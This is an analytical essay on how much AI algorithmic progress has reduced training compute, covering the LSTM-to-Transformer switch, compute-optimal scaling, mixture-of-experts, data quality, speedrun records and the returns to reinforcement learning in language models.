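The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach the same loss. Together, all the changes tested at this size reduce the compute requirement by less than a factor of ten. Ho et al.'s 2024 study of language models implies that the requirement fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

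### A steeper curve

The gap widened when they trained larger models. The 6.3-fold advantage is for a Transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP. At 3 × 10^16 FLOP, the LSTM needed 26 times as much compute to match it. The reducible loss fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal gives

compute the LSTM needs ∝ C^(0.093/0.067) = C^1.39

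efficiency gain = (compute the LSTM needs) ÷ C ∝ C^0.39

where C is the Transformer's compute. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. By 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which the team took as the 2025 frontier, the advantage is about 10,000. They add a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which brings the total to 21,400.

Part of that advantage comes from the better split between parameters and tokens that Hoffmann's team recommended in 2022. Under the earlier rule from Kaplan's team, a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would train a model with 2.7 trillion parameters on fewer than 200 billion tokens. The formula in *On the Origin* puts the gain from correcting this at 1.2 for a run of 10^20 FLOP, nearly 10 at 2 × 10^23 and 28 at 3 × 10^24. The error cost little until runs became large, which helps explain why it lasted two years. (The formula uses the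 original Chinchilla constants. With the re-estimated ones, the last two gains shrink to about 5 and 11.)

On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the Transformer and the better split of compute between model size and training data account for 91% of the 21,400-fold reduction in required compute. From 2012 to 2023, the total reduction was 6,930-fold, or an average of 2.23-fold a year.

A single switch from the LSTM to the Transformer can look like years of invention, as in Davidson's hypothetical example. On a chart of capability against compute, the two architectures' lines start close together, but the Transformer's rises more steeply. The efficiency gain is the horizontal distance between the lines, which shows how much less compute the Transformer needs to reach the same capability. This distance widens as compute increases, so the gain grows every year for a laboratory that switches once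 and afterwards only buys more chips.

The measured rate depends on both the baseline and the scale. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The efficiency of these models grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it does not grow relative to ordinary Transformers, over which their advantage is assumed to be a constant factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points out that the 21,400-fold gain shrinks to 155-fold if compute stays at 10^18 FLOP, and that most of this smaller gain comes from replacing the LSTM.

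Most estimates of software progress don't account for how savings can vary with scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed that a given year's improvements save the same factor at 10^21 FLOP as at 10^25, because they had too little data to test anything else. A regression on both compute and release date can in principle avoid mistaking the effects of scale for software progress, since it should show no progress if later models are no better than earlier ones with the same compute. But the available data barely separate the effects of compute and release date.

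### How far to trust the extrapolation

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* goes too far in treating the study as conclusive proof that progress has favoured large scales. The headline figure is for 2 × 10^23 FLOP, but the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17, so the team had to extrapolate by more than six orders of magnitude. The Transformer runs stopped at about 10^18, five orders of magnitude short.

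A revised version of the paper lowers the 2023 total from 6,930 to 3,360 and shows how sensitive it is to the gap between the two exponents. If that gap is 25% smaller or larger and the curves still pass through the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. The switch to the Transformer and the better split remain the largest contributors throughout.

The LSTM may also have had less favourable settings, since developers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and few people have tried to scale LSTMs. When the team turned off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training, a small LSTM's loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's own fitted curve, an improvement of that size would take about eight times the compute, so this one setting made more difference than the 6.3-fold gap at the smallest scale. The team made this correction,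 but another like it could change the slope.

The total's closeness to 22,000 doesn't confirm much either. If Whitfill is right that the 2024 study overstated progress, an independent method should produce a smaller number. The qualitative result is better supported, because the gap between the designs grew fourfold within the range the team measured.

Mixture-of-experts models provide better evidence of scale dependence. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at Ant Group and found that the saving grows as a power of compute, whereas *On the Origin* assigns these models only a constant factor of 2. They predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP for a design that activates 3.1% of its experts. They then trained such a model, with 0.85 billion active parameters, and an ordinary one with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens.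 The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss using about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, compared with 3.7 × 10^22 for the ordinary model.

That comparison needed no long extrapolation, but the growth of the gain with scale is still inferred from curves fitted to smaller runs. Forethought cites another study that found a 20-fold gain at only 10^20 FLOP, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. The saving is also only in FLOP, since all 17.5 billion of the efficient model's parameters take up memory.

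### Byrnes's account and the reply to it

Steven Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model, draws a sceptical account from *On the Origin* in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, beyond the Transformer itself, amount to less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. He allows a factor of 3 for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5 for five smaller changes in *On the Origin*, and 2 for whatever that study missed. He counts the methods that make long contexts practical separately, but he cannot put a number on them.

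Byrnes also doubts that engineering for particular hardware can produce an exponential trend, because a chip can't be more than 100% busy. This is one of his objections to Dario Amodei's guess of about a fourfold improvement a year. Over the seven years that Amodei had worked on Transformers, that rate would compound to a 16,000-fold improvement.

Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed, buys more, and falls to 40% because the chips have to communicate more. If its engineers then get back to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, even though the only net change is that it has more chips. Commenters replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, not a seven-year average. That is the more natural reading of his sentence, and it weakens Byrnes's objection.

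Byrnes checks his account against Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, about 600 times less than GPT-2 did. He attributes the drop to a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from data. He chose these factors so that they would multiply to 600, so the match shows only that his account is possible.

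The most detailed reply, which a commenter wrote with help from Claude, uses figures from published models. It makes three points:

- Large training runs used 30% of peak speed in 2019 and between 38% and 55% in most later examples, so engineering has at most doubled the useful share. Byrnes had originally allowed up to 20-fold, and he rewrote that part.
- DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 use many methods that *On the Origin* did not test, including finer-grained experts, compressed attention and a variant of an optimiser called Muon.
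- DeepMind's Gopher reached the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, with about a tenth of the compute that two openly documented model families needed.

The second point is correct but does not show how much those methods save. One of the study's authors replied that the study covers 2012 to 2023 and deliberately leaves out later methods. The commenter puts Muon's gain at about a factor of 2. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports a much smaller one. In its experiments, on models from 100 million to 4 billion parameters, Muon needed 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same loss, a gain of less than a factor of 1.2.

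Muon's advantage over AdamW might not last through fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that, with enough pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW perform better after fine-tuning than those pretrained with Muon. In larger models, this reversal happens at fewer tokens per parameter.

The Gopher comparison may even support the opposing view. Gopher came out in 2021 and the other two families in 2023, so later methods should have given those families the advantage. Byrnes notes that DeepMind trained Gopher on a collection with about 20 times as much book text. Either this difference in data or better undisclosed methods at DeepMind could explain the result, and the comparison cannot show which.

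### What the speedruns add

Since 2024, hobbyists and researchers have competed to train a small language model as fast as possible. In the main contest, they use eight H100 chips to train a model with about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed web dataset. Every record comes with its code and training curve, so the contest provides a rare history of how algorithms improved while the data, model size and target stayed the same.

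*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, March 2026) estimates that efficiency at this scale improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year from 2019 to 2026, or roughly 30-fold overall. Almost all of the speedup within the contest came from using fewer FLOP. Better use of the hardware contributed a factor of only about 1.1, though the starting code was already well optimised. Changes to the architecture contributed most, according to a classification that Claude made and Gundlach spot-checked.

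A 30-fold gain is three times what Byrnes allows for the core algorithm, even without mixture-of-experts models. The figure probably overstates useful progress, because contestants tune for one target. Keller Jordan, who started the contest, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work at larger scales.

Gundlach found that the speedrun gains were about the same at 1.5 billion parameters as at 124 million, and if anything slightly larger in the small model. This agrees with the finding in *On the Origin* that most individual improvements cut compute by the same factor at every scale.

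The earlier study's experiments predict a gain of 2.9 at this scale from 2019 to 2023, while the speedrun trend implies 6.8. Gundlach thinks that over-tuning explains some of the difference and that the study probably also missed some innovations.

### Whether better data did most of the work

A steeper curve produces efficiency gains only while compute grows. Ho points out that capabilities kept improving during a year in which training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily than a steeper curve does. The case is even clearer for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which used at most five times GPT-4's compute. On the LSTM-to-Transformer curve, a fivefold increase in compute raises the efficiency gain by a factor of only 1.9, so something else must have produced most of these models' improvement.

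*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues that the falling compute requirement is usually due to better data. Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which he says has practically the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs vastly better. He attributes the difference to larger datasets that match the tested skills much more closely. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of mathematics, code and exam-style questions written for the purpose. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure web content, which benchmarks don't measure.

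He likens this to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century, and to a child whose parents have drilled them for an exam since birth. He also notes that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from AI developers.

Millidge says he is arguing from experience and has no detailed evidence. Qwen3's dataset was larger as well as better, so the example doesn't separate the effect of quality from that of scale. Developers' spending on data shows that they value it, but not how much compute it saves. Millidge proposes testing this directly by training old and new architectures on old and new datasets with the same compute to see where the gains come from.

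Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The datasets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select useful pages from a scrape of the whole web. Because loss on different datasets is not comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

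| | Gain, 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12.0 times | 1.51 times |
| Newer model recipe | 3.7 times | 1.24 times |
| Both together | about 15 times | 1.57 times |

Data produced a 12.0-fold compute gain, about three times the recipe's 3.7-fold gain. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. In compute terms, however, the gains overlap a great deal. If they were independent, they would multiply to 44-fold, but the measured joint gain is about a third of that. In the ablations of *On the Origin*, too, improvements were worth less in combination than their separate gains would imply.

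The choice of benchmark also affects the result. Training on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, gave worse results than training on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that such material helps little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A coding test might well have reversed the order.

They doubt that their numbers capture the main value of better models. They think much model research aimed to make larger amounts of compute usable at all, by keeping long training runs stable and fitting them into memory. Those problems don't arise in an experiment with 10^19 FLOP, so it shows no gain from solving them.

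Gundlach is more sceptical that data quality explains the GPT-2 replications. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag with fewer than 30 billion tokens of filtered educational text, while GPT-2 had used about 100 billion. But OpenAI had trained on a small dataset many times over, and a larger one would have helped even without better filtering. Gundlach guesses that better quality at a fixed dataset size is worth a factor of 2 to 4. He is more sympathetic to Millidge's view for specialised tests such as hard mathematics.

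The sources disagree partly because they measure progress differently. *On the Origin* uses loss on a fixed body of web text, and targeted data hardly improves that loss. The paper also includes no experiments on data. Millidge, like Patel and Han, looks at benchmark scores, which targeted data can improve a lot. Both findings about the importance of data can therefore be correct.

### Filtering in larger runs

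Selecting better data may also help less as models grow. Careful selection helps a small model because its capacity is limited, but a large one may be able to learn from almost any text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested this on a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers applied five standard filters, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text, then trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text as often as needed.

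For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, text from four of the five filters gave better results than the raw text, and longer training seemed unlikely to change that. But for models with 330 million parameters or more, the raw text eventually gave better results than text from any of the filters. Adding pages with their words in random order even helped the 330-million-parameter model once it had trained on about 11 billion tokens. Such pages still contain information about which words occur together, and a large enough model can apparently use it without learning to write scrambled sentences.

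The setup favours raw text, because the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens to train on repeatedly, but it resembles the position of a developer with more compute than text. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison for one of the filters with larger samples. They predicted that the raw version of a 240-trillion-token archive would give better results than the filtered version at about 10^30 FLOP, some 2,000 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

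Filtering is therefore still worthwhile, but the best filter probably becomes looser as runs grow. The 12-fold gain from data at 10^19 FLOP may shrink at the frontier, while the gains from mixture-of-experts models grow. But the experiment could also understate what data contributes. The public datasets that Patel and Han used are mostly selections from the same web pages, and they leave out the expert-written and synthetic data on which developers now spend heavily.

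### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3

These measurements allow a rough answer to Ho's puzzle. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the largest item in *On the Origin*, the switch from LSTMs, explains none of the difference between the two models. Suppose that someone had scaled up GPT-2's methods to DeepSeek-V3's compute, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, using the rule that Kaplan's team published in 2020. The later improvements would then be worth roughly this much:

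| Improvement | Gain | Source of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Better split between parameters and tokens | 11 to 28 | re-estimated or original Chinchilla constants |
| Mixture of experts | 7 to 20 | two studies, at 10^22 FLOP or less |
| Other changes to the model and its training | 1.3 to 3.7 | small retraining experiments |
| Better data | 2 to 12 | text quality alone, or the whole change in public datasets |

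Multiplying these gains gives a combined factor of 200 to 25,000, or 2.5 to 5.6 times a year. The true figure is probably below the top of that range, since gains overlap when developers combine them. Each item's value at frontier scale is also a guess, because nobody has published a retraining experiment anywhere near 10^24 FLOP.

Even 25,000 is about 40 times smaller than a million. Ho's tenfold rate includes post-training, distillation and synthetic data, which the table omits. Either these account for the remaining factor of 40, or the compute requirement fell more slowly than tenfold a year over this period.

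## Whether reinforcement learning changes the return on compute

Reinforcement learning (RL) is part of the post-training that this tally leaves out. Since 2024 it has become one of the main ways developers teach language models to reason and to carry out long tasks. It uses compute very differently from pretraining, so the pretraining curves cannot show how much capability another FLOP of RL will add. The early returns were excellent. Researchers disagree about how long such returns can last, and developers rarely publish the RL compute figures that would help settle the question.

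### One step of training

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical setup. A model with 8 billion parameters learns to solve mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. In each step:

1. The model attempts 48 problems 16 times each, making 768 attempts. An attempt can run to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution.
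2. The program gives each attempt a reward, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training software subtracts the average reward of the 16 attempts at the same problem. The difference is called the advantage.
4. The software adjusts the weights so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become a little more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage a little less likely.

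If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem, even though it used as much compute on it as on any other.

Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six more. If every attempt ran to its limit, one step would need

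768 × 14,336 tokens × 8 × (8 × 10^9 parameters) ≈ 7 × 10^17 FLOP

Sampling the attempts takes a quarter of these operations but usually a larger share of the time, because the model has to generate tokens one after another but can process a finished attempt all at once. Developers therefore assign some chips to sampling and others to training, and each group may have to wait for the other. Khatri and colleagues compared a common arrangement with a pipeline that sends new weights to the sampling chips as soon as they are ready. The pipeline reached about the same final performance with much less computing time.

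### How little a pass or fail reveals

Toby Ord thinks the returns to pretraining are poor and the returns to RL are worse. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), he compares how much information the two kinds of training provide.

In pretraining, the text supplies the correct answer at every token. Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, so that is the most a model could learn from each token. As the model gets better at predicting the next token, each one provides less information, which Ord estimates at about 3 bits for most of the training run.

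In RL, the model wrote the attempt itself, so on a self-contained problem the only news from outside is the verdict at the end. If the model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail verdict carries on average

−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits

This is largest, at 1 bit, when the model succeeds half the time. It falls to 0.47 bits at a success rate of 90% and to 0.08 bits at 99%.

| Training | Tokens per signal | Information per token |
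|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, at the start | 1 | up to 16 bits |
| Pretraining, most of the run | 1 | about 3 bits |
| RL on contest mathematics | more than 10,000 | under 0.0001 bits |
| RL on long software tasks | perhaps 1 million | under 0.000001 bits |

The step described above would provide at most 768 bits. Pretraining with the same compute would cover about 15 million tokens and provide around 44 million bits, some 57,000 times as much.

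Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits and that a model may absorb much less information than it receives. Developers can also make each grade more informative by giving partial credit. Bits differ in value too, since it is almost always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded and almost never useful to know the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

His best guess is that scarce information limits the breadth of what RL teaches more than the depth. DeepMind's game-playing systems soon became far better than humans at Atari games and Go, but training a system on one Atari game usually made it harder for it to learn another. He therefore expects RL to bring large gains on the skills developers train and fewer unplanned gains elsewhere. Dario Amodei expects broad gains beyond the trained skills once the practice tasks are varied enough, as happened with pretraining text. Benchmark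 scores are poor evidence for either view, because developers tend to train on the skills that benchmarks test.

### Ten thousand times the compute

Ord's other argument, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, does not depend on information theory. It uses numbers from charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. On AIME, an American mathematics contest, a 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. A 100-fold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

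Both sets of points lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute, but the RL line is about half as steep. The same improvement therefore takes twice as many orders of magnitude:

RL factor ≈ (inference factor)²

Matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. OpenAI's chart for the next model, o3, fits this square rule, since a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 26% to 88%. Ord also finds that o3, which used ten times o1's RL compute, matched o1's performance with about a third as many tokens, close to the factor of √10, or 3.2, that the rule predicts.

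He then compares RL with pretraining. By two earlier estimates, 1,000 times the inference compute helps about as much as 100 times the training compute, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. Squaring 1,000 gives a million-fold increase in RL compute for one such step. This figure is much less certain than the 10,000, because it squares an uncertain estimate and one of the two sources is based on board games.

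Even so, RL was a bargain while developers were doing little of it. If pretraining compute is 1, the totals are:

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

A developer in the first row can do ten times as much RL with 9% more training compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase requires 5.5 times as much training compute, and later ones require closer to ten times as much. In November 2025, Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point. He expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

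It is hard to say how close they were. Khatri and colleagues put the RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. For the related DeepSeek-R1, Epoch AI's estimates imply that the extra training on top of DeepSeek-V3 used about 18% of V3's compute. Epoch AI guesses 10% for o3 and between 10% and 100% for Grok 4. For the additional post-training of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese reasoning model, its range is 1% to 100%.

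### A shifted curve or a flatter one

Amodei observes that performance on many RL tasks improves in proportion to the logarithm of training. OpenAI's charts show the same pattern, and Ord relies on it, so the observation does not rebut him, although it is sometimes offered as an answer. The disagreement is over how steeply performance rises with the logarithm of training and how much training developers can afford.

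Ord's two arguments are also less closely connected than they look. Suppose performance rises by s points for every tenfold increase in useful information, and RL provides a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. Then

performance = constant + s × log₁₀(C/10,000) = constant + s × log₁₀ C − 4s

The RL curve is 4s points lower but just as steep. A constant inefficiency, however large, delays RL's gains but doesn't reduce the gain from each further tenfold increase in compute. The curve flattens only if the information per FLOP keeps falling during training.

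It may do so, because attempts get longer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps, roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If the length of an attempt grows as n^k after n steps, total compute C grows as n^(k+1), so

log n ∝ (log C)/(k + 1)

With k = 1, the curve is half as steep as it would be if attempts stayed the same length, and 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. This accounts for much of the gap Ord describes, but not all of it. If reinforcement learning needs a million-fold increase in compute where pretraining needs a hundredfold one, its slope is only a third as steep as pretraining's.

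Reusing training problems could explain some of the rest of the flattening. While RL was cheap, developers could increase compute faster than they could write good problems, so models trained on the same ones many times. Khatri and colleagues, for instance, trained repeatedly on a set of about 53,000 problems. New problems should help, and developers have more reason to pay for them as RL compute becomes expensive. Both causes of the flattening are therefore partly under developers' control.

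The exchange rate between RL and inference also assumes that one can replace the other. It implies that xAI could have trained Grok 4 with a ten-thousandth of the RL compute, let it use 100 times as much inference compute, and got the same results. That seems unlikely, because a model with little RL soon stops benefiting from extra reasoning time. Ord himself credits RL with enabling Claude 3.7 Sonnet to make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long. He is right that the user then pays for those tokens with every answer. But comparing slopes in the middle of the range of inference compute doesn't measure how much RL extends that range.

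### Ceilings and speed

Until late 2025, outsiders had little besides company charts to go on. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, then used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on a systematic study. They tracked the share of 1,000 held-out problems that a model solved and fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) × 1/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Researchers usually fit a power law to pretraining loss, but a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, and the team found the S-curve more stable.

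In the longest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model and extrapolated it to 100,000. The later results closely followed the prediction. The same method also worked for a larger mixture-of-experts model.

Under the formula, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes 16^(1/B) times as much compute. The team's recipe, ScaleRL, had a B of about 2, so it needed about four times as much. Ord's factor of 10,000 would correspond to a B of only 0.3.

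The two figures measure different things. Khatri and colleagues tracked one model's performance on one set of problems, as a share of the best it could reach with its training recipe. OpenAI's charts show absolute scores and span two models, and OpenAI could have changed anything between them. Both figures could be right if performance under each recipe rises fast and levels off, and developers then move to a recipe with a higher ceiling. A line through a series of such curves would look much shallower than any one of them. At ten times C_mid, a run with a B of 2 has already made 99% of its possible gain, so the long-run return on RL compute would depend mainly on how easily developers can raise the ceiling.

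Starting from a standard recipe, the team found these effects:

| Change | Ceiling | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | from 0.52 to 0.61 | – |
| Newer formulas for turning rewards into weight changes | much higher | – |
| Larger model | much higher | passes the small model with a sixth of its RL compute |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | higher | slower at first |
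| Larger batches of attempts | higher | slower at first |
| Dropping problems the model already solves 90% of the time | higher | – |
| Pipelined sampling | about the same | much faster |
| More attempts at fewer problems | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Some of these changes look bad in a short experiment and good in a long one, so a laboratory that chooses its methods based on small runs can pick the wrong ones. The team suggests fitting the curve early and comparing estimated ceilings instead of current scores.

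However, design choices don't divide neatly into those that affect the ceiling and those that affect speed. When the team started from the finished recipe and undid one choice at a time, most versions reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Going back to ordinary precision, which had seemed so harmful, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but did hurt the larger one. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the measured value of a Transformer component depended on what it was combined with.

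These runs were also small by frontier standards. Even at the chips' full 16-bit speed, 100,000 GPU-hours would come to about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of a 10^26 run. Nearly all the problems were mathematics. Khatri and colleagues left for future work a law that combines pretraining compute, model size and RL data, which a developer would need to divide a budget between pretraining and RL. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in training compute, but it covers RL outside language modelling, so it doesn't supply that law.

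### Equal loss and unequal scores

The most direct evidence that RL adds capability comes from models with the same pretraining loss. Jared Kaplan compared such models in December 2026, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
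| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 140 |

(OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data, so the Sonnets' losses can't be compared with those of the OpenAI models.)

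As Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage. If GPT-4o and o3 have the same loss, most of the 22 points between them probably came from what OpenAI did after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI instead put far more compute into pretraining, which lowered the loss and added 10 points over GPT-4o, less than half of o3's gain.

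The Llama models allow a rough estimate of how much more pretraining compute it would have taken to match o3's gain over GPT-4o. On Epoch AI's version of the index, GPT-4o scored 128 and o3 scored 147. The largest Llama 3.1 model used about 50 times the compute of the smallest and scored 12 points higher, or about 7 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, matching o3's gain would take about 360 times the pretraining compute. In the Llama 2 family, tenfold compute added 19 points, which lowers the estimate to about 9 times. The scores of the small Llama 2 models are very uncertain, so neither estimate deserves much confidence. But if o3's RL used about a tenth as much compute as its pretraining, as Epoch AI guesses, even the lower estimate implies that RL raised the score far more than the same amount of extra pretraining would have.

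OpenAI has not said how much RL compute o3 used, so nobody can calculate the return on it. Post-training also includes other methods, such as training on worked examples that people or other models wrote. Part of the gain came from longer reasoning at run time. Epoch AI, for instance, scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking. Cotra and Denain also note that OpenAI measures its loss on text from its own codebase, so two models with equal losses could still differ in how much mathematics they learned in pretraining.

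The comparison also describes a particular period, 2024 and early 2025, when these companies drew large gains from RL while loss barely moved. By late 2026, loss was falling again. According to 机器之心, an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 had a much lower pretraining loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

### The acceleration after 2024

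If RL raised the return on compute, progress should have sped up when developers adopted RL. Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the best ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a factor of 1.85 (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). Two lines fit the data better than one, though not overwhelmingly.

The timing of the bend is hard to explain by RL alone. The best fit puts the bend in April 2024, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024, but OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The method may have placed the bend too early, because lines that have to meet will bend before a sudden jump in scores. Or something else, such as better data, may already have begun to speed up progress.

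The contrast is clearer when the models are separated by type. OpenAI's models that answer without long reasoning improved from 126 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 137 (GPT-4.5, February 2025), a little under 6 points a year. The best reasoning models improved from 142 (o1, December 2024) to 162 (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) in Epoch AI's later scores, or nearly 14 points a year. This contrast probably exaggerates the effect of RL, because developers moved their best people and most of their attention to reasoning models, and nobody knows how fast the other models would have improved with the same effort.

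The frontier also hides differences between companies. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, argues that the acceleration of 2024 was really OpenAI's alone, and that Anthropic's came only in late 2025. Epoch AI's scores bear this out:

| Company | Period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o (March 2022 – May 2024) | 4.5 |
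| OpenAI | GPT-4o to GPT-5 (May 2024 – August 2025) | 17.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (July 2023 – September 2025) | 12 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (September 2025 – June 2026) | 23 |

Rates calculated from two end points are crude, and Claude 2's score could be off by several points. Still, each company appears to have sped up once, Anthropic later than OpenAI. nostalgebraist suspects that both accelerations reflect the arrival of large-scale RL.

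METR, which assessed Anthropic's research in November 2026, estimates that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval from 1.3 to 3, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It has a different explanation for the acceleration, most of which it thinks probably comes from AI doing AI research.

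Neither explanation fits all the evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already a reasoning model in February 2025, while Anthropic's progress was still steady. RL seems to have kept the company on its old trend while the Sonnets' pretraining loss stayed flat, and nostalgebraist has to assume that much larger-scale RL came later. But OpenAI's pretraining loss also began falling faster in early 2026. RL cannot have lowered that loss directly, so at least one company was improving for some other reason by then. Anthropic has not published yearly figures for its RL compute, which would help decide the question.

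### New abilities or old ones drawn out

Researchers also disagree about whether RL creates new abilities or only makes a model use those it gained in pretraining. If RL only draws out existing abilities, its returns end once it has drawn out all of them, and further progress needs a better base model. If it creates new ones, there may be no such limit.

Yue and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for the first view. They compared base models with their RL-trained versions and gave both many attempts at each problem. The RL-trained versions did better with a single attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and then solved more of the problems.

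The pattern is easy to reproduce using the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k if each attempt succeeds with probability p. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and RL raises the success rate to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other.

| Attempts per problem | Base model solves | RL-trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
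| 200 | 98% | 50% |

In this example, RL made the model far more useful without teaching it to solve anything new, and even narrowed what it can do.

This is plausible because a problem that the model never solves gives zero advantage in training, so the model learns nothing from it. *CoScale-RL* (2026) tries to get around this limit by collecting more and more worked solutions to such problems and training the model on them first. RL begins on a problem only when the model can sometimes solve it.

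The small amount of information supports the same conclusion. Khatri and colleagues' longest run lasted 7,400 steps. At 768 attempts per step, that provides at most 5.7 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes, for a model whose weights take up around 16 gigabytes. This seems too little to build a large body of knowledge, but it could be plenty to select and strengthen good habits the model already has.

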